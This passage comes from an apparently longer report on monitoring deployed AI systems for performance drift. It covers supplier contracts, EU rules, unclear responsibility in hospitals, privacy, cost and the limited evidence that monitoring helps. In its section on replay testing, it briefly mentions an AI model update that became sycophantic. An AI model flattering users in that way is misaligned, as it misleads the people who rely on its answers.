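A fairer contract would cover what the supplier controls. It could promise notice of changes, a period in which the old and new versions both run, and a limit on how far the score may fall on an agreed test. Suppose the test has 1,000 cases and 12% of the answers switch between right and wrong after an update. If the switches were equally likely in either direction, the standard error of the change in score would be

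*√(0.12 ÷ 1,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points*

A three-point fall would then be unlikely to be chance. The company should keep the cases secret from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the model to them. It should also replace old cases as its business changes. The score would still be a proxy for solved problems.

EU law will require some of this cooperation for high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 25, a provider and the supplier of its underlying model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches punishable by fines. A hospital that buys the finished system is not a party to that agreement, so it may have to negotiate its own access.

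A company that adapts someone else's AI system for a high-risk use can become its provider. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that the system must not be converted to high-risk use. If the original provider's terms say this, the company could have to monitor the system without a right to that help.

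### The "responsibility vacuum" in hospitals

Even within one hospital, it may be unclear who should monitor an AI system. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, New York University researchers interviewed 21 experts, of whom ten worked in clinical informatics, five in law or ethics, three in computer science and three as clinicians. They recruited interviewees through personal contacts, academic websites and other interviewees' recommendations, and stopped when no new themes emerged.

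Nearly all the interviewees discussed drift or problems caused by poor data and modelling, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI. One informatics chief recalled that nobody monitored anything five years earlier, so the hospital started with an annual check. A computer scientist described a non-AI laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense.

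Interviewees tended to assign monitoring to someone else. One machine learning researcher doubted that checking deployment was a researcher's job, and thought hospital IT teams were too burdened by old software to do it. A legal expert said that relying on doctors to catch errors was like sending everyone except the goalkeeper off a football pitch. Nurses might each notice one strange result for a patient from a small group, months apart, without anyone connecting the cases. People who understand a model also often leave for better-paid jobs, which makes this worse.

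The study argues that hospitals also have a reason not to monitor, since they may avoid liability for harms they never discovered. The interviews better support a simpler explanation, that people knew about the risks but cared more about not being "left behind". They don't establish that any hospital avoided monitoring to escape liability. The sample was small and all the interviewees did some academic research, so the study can't show how common the problem is. Stanford's monitoring plans name who must act on each measure, so the vacuum isn't universal.

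One interviewee suggested copying the rules for US hospital laboratories, which must appoint a director to oversee tests locally, even those the FDA has approved. The director can delegate the work but remains the single point of contact. For the readmission model, such a person would need enough authority to obtain data from the IT team and make the supplier answer questions. The US banking guidance includes a similar idea called *effective challenge*, which means review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

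### Privacy and cost

Sharing data would help hospitals and suppliers monitor together, but privacy limits how much they can share. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also block sharing. Removing names may not make the data anonymous, because times and other details can still identify someone.

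The hospital could send totals, rather than patient records, to its supplier. With 1,000 discharges a month, a table of predicted and actual readmissions in ten risk bands would have about 100 patients per band, enough for a rough check of calibration. To look for the cause of any miscalibration, the supplier might also want the figures split by four age groups, three languages and ten wards. That would create 1,200 cells for 1,000 patients, so many would be empty, and a cell with one patient would reveal whether that patient had been readmitted.

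Workshop attendees also cited cost as a reason to avoid monitoring, especially when it needs human reviewers or covers long tasks by AI agents. They had trouble hiring experts, and one complained that approval for a field study could take months. Another said suppliers have little incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. These comments are anonymous and don't show how often monitoring is too expensive.

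If each case took 15 minutes, the support company's monthly audit of 420 outcomes would take 105 hours, or about 70% of one employee's time. An organisation that audited 20 AI systems this way would need about 14 people. It could reserve full audits for the systems that can do the most harm, as the proportionality rule in Article 72 and the banking guidance's focus on the most important models both suggest.

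Suppliers can detect a decline sooner by combining results from many customers. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same readmission model, and each discharges 20 patients a month from a particular small group of patients. If a monitor needs 570 cases to detect a decline in that group, one hospital would need more than two years to collect them, while all 50 together would need less than three weeks. A fault at a single hospital might not show up in the combined figures, so each hospital would still need to check its own data feed and results.

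## How good is the evidence that such monitoring works?

People who say that monitoring works may mean any of three things:

- *Earlier detection*: the monitor finds real deterioration before users report it.
- *Tolerable false alarms*: staff can afford to investigate every alarm, including the false ones.
- *Better outcomes*: customers or patients end up better off than they would have been without the monitor.

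A monitor can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. If the support assistant gets worse on 1 June, a well-designed monitor may raise a correct alarm on 24 June, but that isn't early if complaints alerted the company on 10 June. An alarm on 5 June would be early, but it wouldn't help if the engineers ignored it or couldn't fix the problem.

### What researchers have tested

Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. The other 16 report practitioners' methods and difficulties. The 78 offer this evidence of effectiveness:

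| Evidence | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled tests (22 on datasets, two with users) | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Most of the 45 are websites for monitoring tools. One supplier says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another says that it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, but these figures measure popularity. A third, Sentry, reports that engineers resolve incidents 20–30% faster. That would be relevant evidence, but the company has not published a formal evaluation.

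The dataset tests mainly check whether a monitor detects failures the researchers already know about. Few evaluations measure what happened to the people or businesses that relied on the system. There is also little evidence on some of the hardest problems, since no source covers all five layers of a system and only two monitor relation drift.

Naveed and colleagues classified the evaluations without pooling their results, so these counts don't measure how often monitoring succeeds. They do show that live tests are rarely published, though companies may have tested their tools privately. The review excluded methods with no link to practitioners or real deployment, so it probably leaves out much of the statistical research on detecting drift. After a pilot on 10 sources, two authors each extracted the data from half of the rest, so most classifications depend on one person's reading.

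Chen and colleagues found in Microsoft's incident records that people had to report more than a third of the incidents in its live generative AI services. False alarm rates were 11.0% in those services and 3.8% in other cloud services, levels that many teams could tolerate. Incidents in the generative AI services also took longer to bring under control, averaging 1.12 time units, compared with 0.65 in the other services (Microsoft does not disclose the unit). Chen and colleagues attribute the delay partly to human reports, which often reach the wrong team first.

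These figures don't show whether monitors found the same faults faster than users did. Also, most of the severe incidents involved degraded performance or failed deployment, which are easier to detect automatically than a wrong answer.

### Evidence from medicine

A 2024 review of public FDA summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 found that 62 of the summaries (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, meaning one that follows results as they happen. Dolin and colleagues cite this review for the common claim that only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA have a plan for such surveillance.

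A study is more than a plan, and a manufacturer may have either without mentioning it in the summary. These summaries leave out a great deal, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 6.1% reported safety risks. The 9% is therefore evidence of poor public documentation, but it can't show how many manufacturers monitor their devices or whether monitoring helps.

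Kolla and colleagues' analysis of the veterans' algorithm shows what a monitor could have found. It covered 27.8 million yearly scores for 7.2 million veterans. They found the fall in precision described earlier, and they estimate that in the final year the algorithm wrongly flagged 18,288 more veterans than it would have at its original false positive rate.

This decline would have been easy to detect by tracking precision, the share of flags that were correct. Precision fell from about 18.4% for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores. With more than 550,000 veterans flagged each year, that drop is nearly 40 times its standard error. But the algorithm classified 89.9% of all veterans correctly in both 2016 and 2020. Hospital stays and deaths had become rarer, so a rise in correct "low-risk" classifications cancelled out the fall in correct flags. The AUC also stayed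 stable.

Detecting the decline would not have explained it. Kolla and colleagues link it mainly to the pandemic, but most of the 90 days after the December 2019 scores came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. This version of the algorithm had been in use since January 2019, so care prompted by its flags may have prevented some of the events it predicted. The study is good evidence that deterioration happens, but it tested no monitor and used only one score per veteran per year, so it doesn't show that monitoring would have helped anyone.

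*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a monitoring platform in a simulation. Researchers at two NHS trusts in Britain ran 898 and 564 old chest X-rays through two commercial AI tools. The platform tracked the images, the tools' findings and how often human readers accepted them. Each trust processed its own X-rays and shared only combined results, which is why the platform is called "federated". Those results reached the dashboard in an average of 20 seconds, so the platform is technically feasible.

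The study provides much less evidence that the alarms were useful. At the first trust, the platform flagged 78 images as unusual, and the researchers report that 90% of these had real quality problems, such as poor positioning. However, they had set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images, so the platform would have flagged nearly one in ten however good they were. The 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many unflagged images had similar problems.

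CUSUM charts signalled four changes in how often the tools reported particular findings. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of charts, so 80 charts would produce about four signals by chance. Neither supplier updated its tool during the study, and nobody introduced a fault on purpose, so the researchers had no known deterioration to check the alarms against.

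Four readers at each trust also reviewed 180 X-rays apiece over three months. At the second trust, the readers' agreement with the AI rose from about 70% to 83%, according to the fitted model. This could be over-reliance or justified trust, but the researchers could not determine which because they had no true diagnoses.

The clearest failure was that the monitoring platform kept its raw data for only 30 days, so the researchers lost the second trust's records of images and AI findings before they could analyse them. They did not test corrective actions. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

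### Three ways to test a monitor

An organisation can *replay* a past incident by feeding old records to the monitor in their original order, with each label delayed as long as it was at the time. It then compares when the monitor first raised an alarm with when users' reports convinced staff that something was wrong, and counts false alarms in months without incidents. A replay can also reveal a bad measure. For example, a monitor based on thumbs-up clicks would probably have raised no alarm during OpenAI's sycophantic update.

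The organisation must choose the monitor's settings using other data, which apparently wasn't done in the seven-hospital study of triggered retraining. Replay also covers only incidents that somebody noticed, which may be few. A monitor that detects all five incidents in a test could still have a true detection rate as low as 55%.

*Fault injection* provides more cases. The support company could give a copy of the assistant the old returns policy, or switch a data field from seconds to milliseconds, and see which monitors react. No real customer receives the copy's answers, so there are no 14-day labels. To test the outcome monitor, the company can relabel a random 7.5% of the successes in old records as failures, which lowers the success rate from 80% to 74%. The company knows exactly when this fault began and can repeat the test hundreds of times, with and without the fault.

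Engineers can inject only the faults they can imagine, and these are often neater than real ones. The label-free method of Amoukou and colleagues, for example, detected artificial shifts much better than natural ones. The company can make the test more realistic by not telling the engineer on duty about it, but a manager who knows should be able to stop an unnecessary rollback.

The third test is a *comparison with periodic review*, because a new monitor should do better than someone checking a sample once a month. Suppose both methods receive 420 audited outcomes a month and raise a false alarm once every 20 months on average. The review tests each month's total, while a CUSUM monitor, designed to detect a fall to 74%, updates after every case. Their average delays, not counting the 14-day wait for labels, are roughly:

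| Change in success rate | Monthly review | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 74% | 33 days | 24 days |
| 80% to 40% | 17 days | 2–3 days |

CUSUM detects the smaller fall about nine days sooner. At 10,000 conversations a month, the decline would leave about 180 more customers with an unsolved problem during those nine days. The advantage is much larger in a collapse, but customers would probably complain within hours, long before any 14-day label arrived. Comparing only detection times also undervalues the review, because someone who reads conversations may notice a problem that nobody thought to measure.

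None of these tests can show that monitoring improves outcomes. Showing that requires comparing places with and without the monitor, and real deteriorations are so rare that one organisation would need years to do it. *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Anderson, Ilieş and colleagues, 2020) describes a suitable design from outside AI, called a *stepped wedge* trial. Hospitals switch from traditional infection surveillance to control charts at different times, in random order, and the researchers compare infection rates under the two methods. *Sound the alarm* (Stohs) adds that blinded epidemiologists judged whether each signal needed further investigation, which makes enthusiasm for the new charts less likely to affect the decision. A supplier with 50 hospital customers could introduce AI monitoring in the same way.

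### Do the alarms help anyone?

Even if monitors detect changes, they may not be worth having. Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the investigating. The difficulty their sources report most often is working out which part of a system caused a fault (31 reports). Another 30 reports concern missing skills or unclear responsibility, and some sources report both difficulties. A company that adds monitors but nobody to investigate their alerts may get more alarms without more repairs.

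Dashboards can also give false reassurance. Kolla and colleagues examined the share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit, a measure adapted from one the veterans' health service uses. It stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, while the share of those visits that went to veterans who neither entered hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Some of these veterans may still have needed palliative care, but the mix of patients receiving visits had changed.

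An alarm about bad outputs may not mean that anyone is worse off. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a language model that advised clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. But in 118 encounters (8.0%), an existing risk to the patient was fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that evidence that governance processes reduce patient harm "remains limited".

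The best evidence that such monitoring works comes from surgery. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* summarises a trial in which hospitals used control charts to monitor surgical outcomes for two years. Major adverse events within 30 days, such as death or another operation, were 0.9 percentage points less common than in the control hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or about one fewer for every 110 patients.

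The trial provides evidence of better outcomes, which research on AI monitoring mostly lacks. But it also relied on local champions, staff who promoted the charts, and they may account for some of the improvement. Surgeons can also change how they work, whereas a hospital that rents an AI model may have to wait for its supplier to change it. The result therefore supports monitoring by people who can act on it, but gives little support to a dashboard alone.

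The Kenyan case also supports the sceptic less than it first seems to, because it is an argument for monitoring outcomes as well as outputs. Researchers could judge how much the harmful recommendations mattered only because they had followed patients for 14 days. If the clinics had seen only the 7.8% figure, they might have withdrawn a tool that caused no detectable increase in treatment failure.

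Without monitoring, an organisation depends on users to report problems, and in medicine those reports are poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's adverse event reports on AI devices were missing substantial data and were often inaccurate or vague. Chatbot users can at least see a bad answer, so a chatbot monitor needs to improve on what their complaints already reveal. But a veteran whom an algorithm wrongly ranks as high-risk can't notice the mistake in the same way, and complaints would have been very unlikely to reveal the 18,288 additional false flags.
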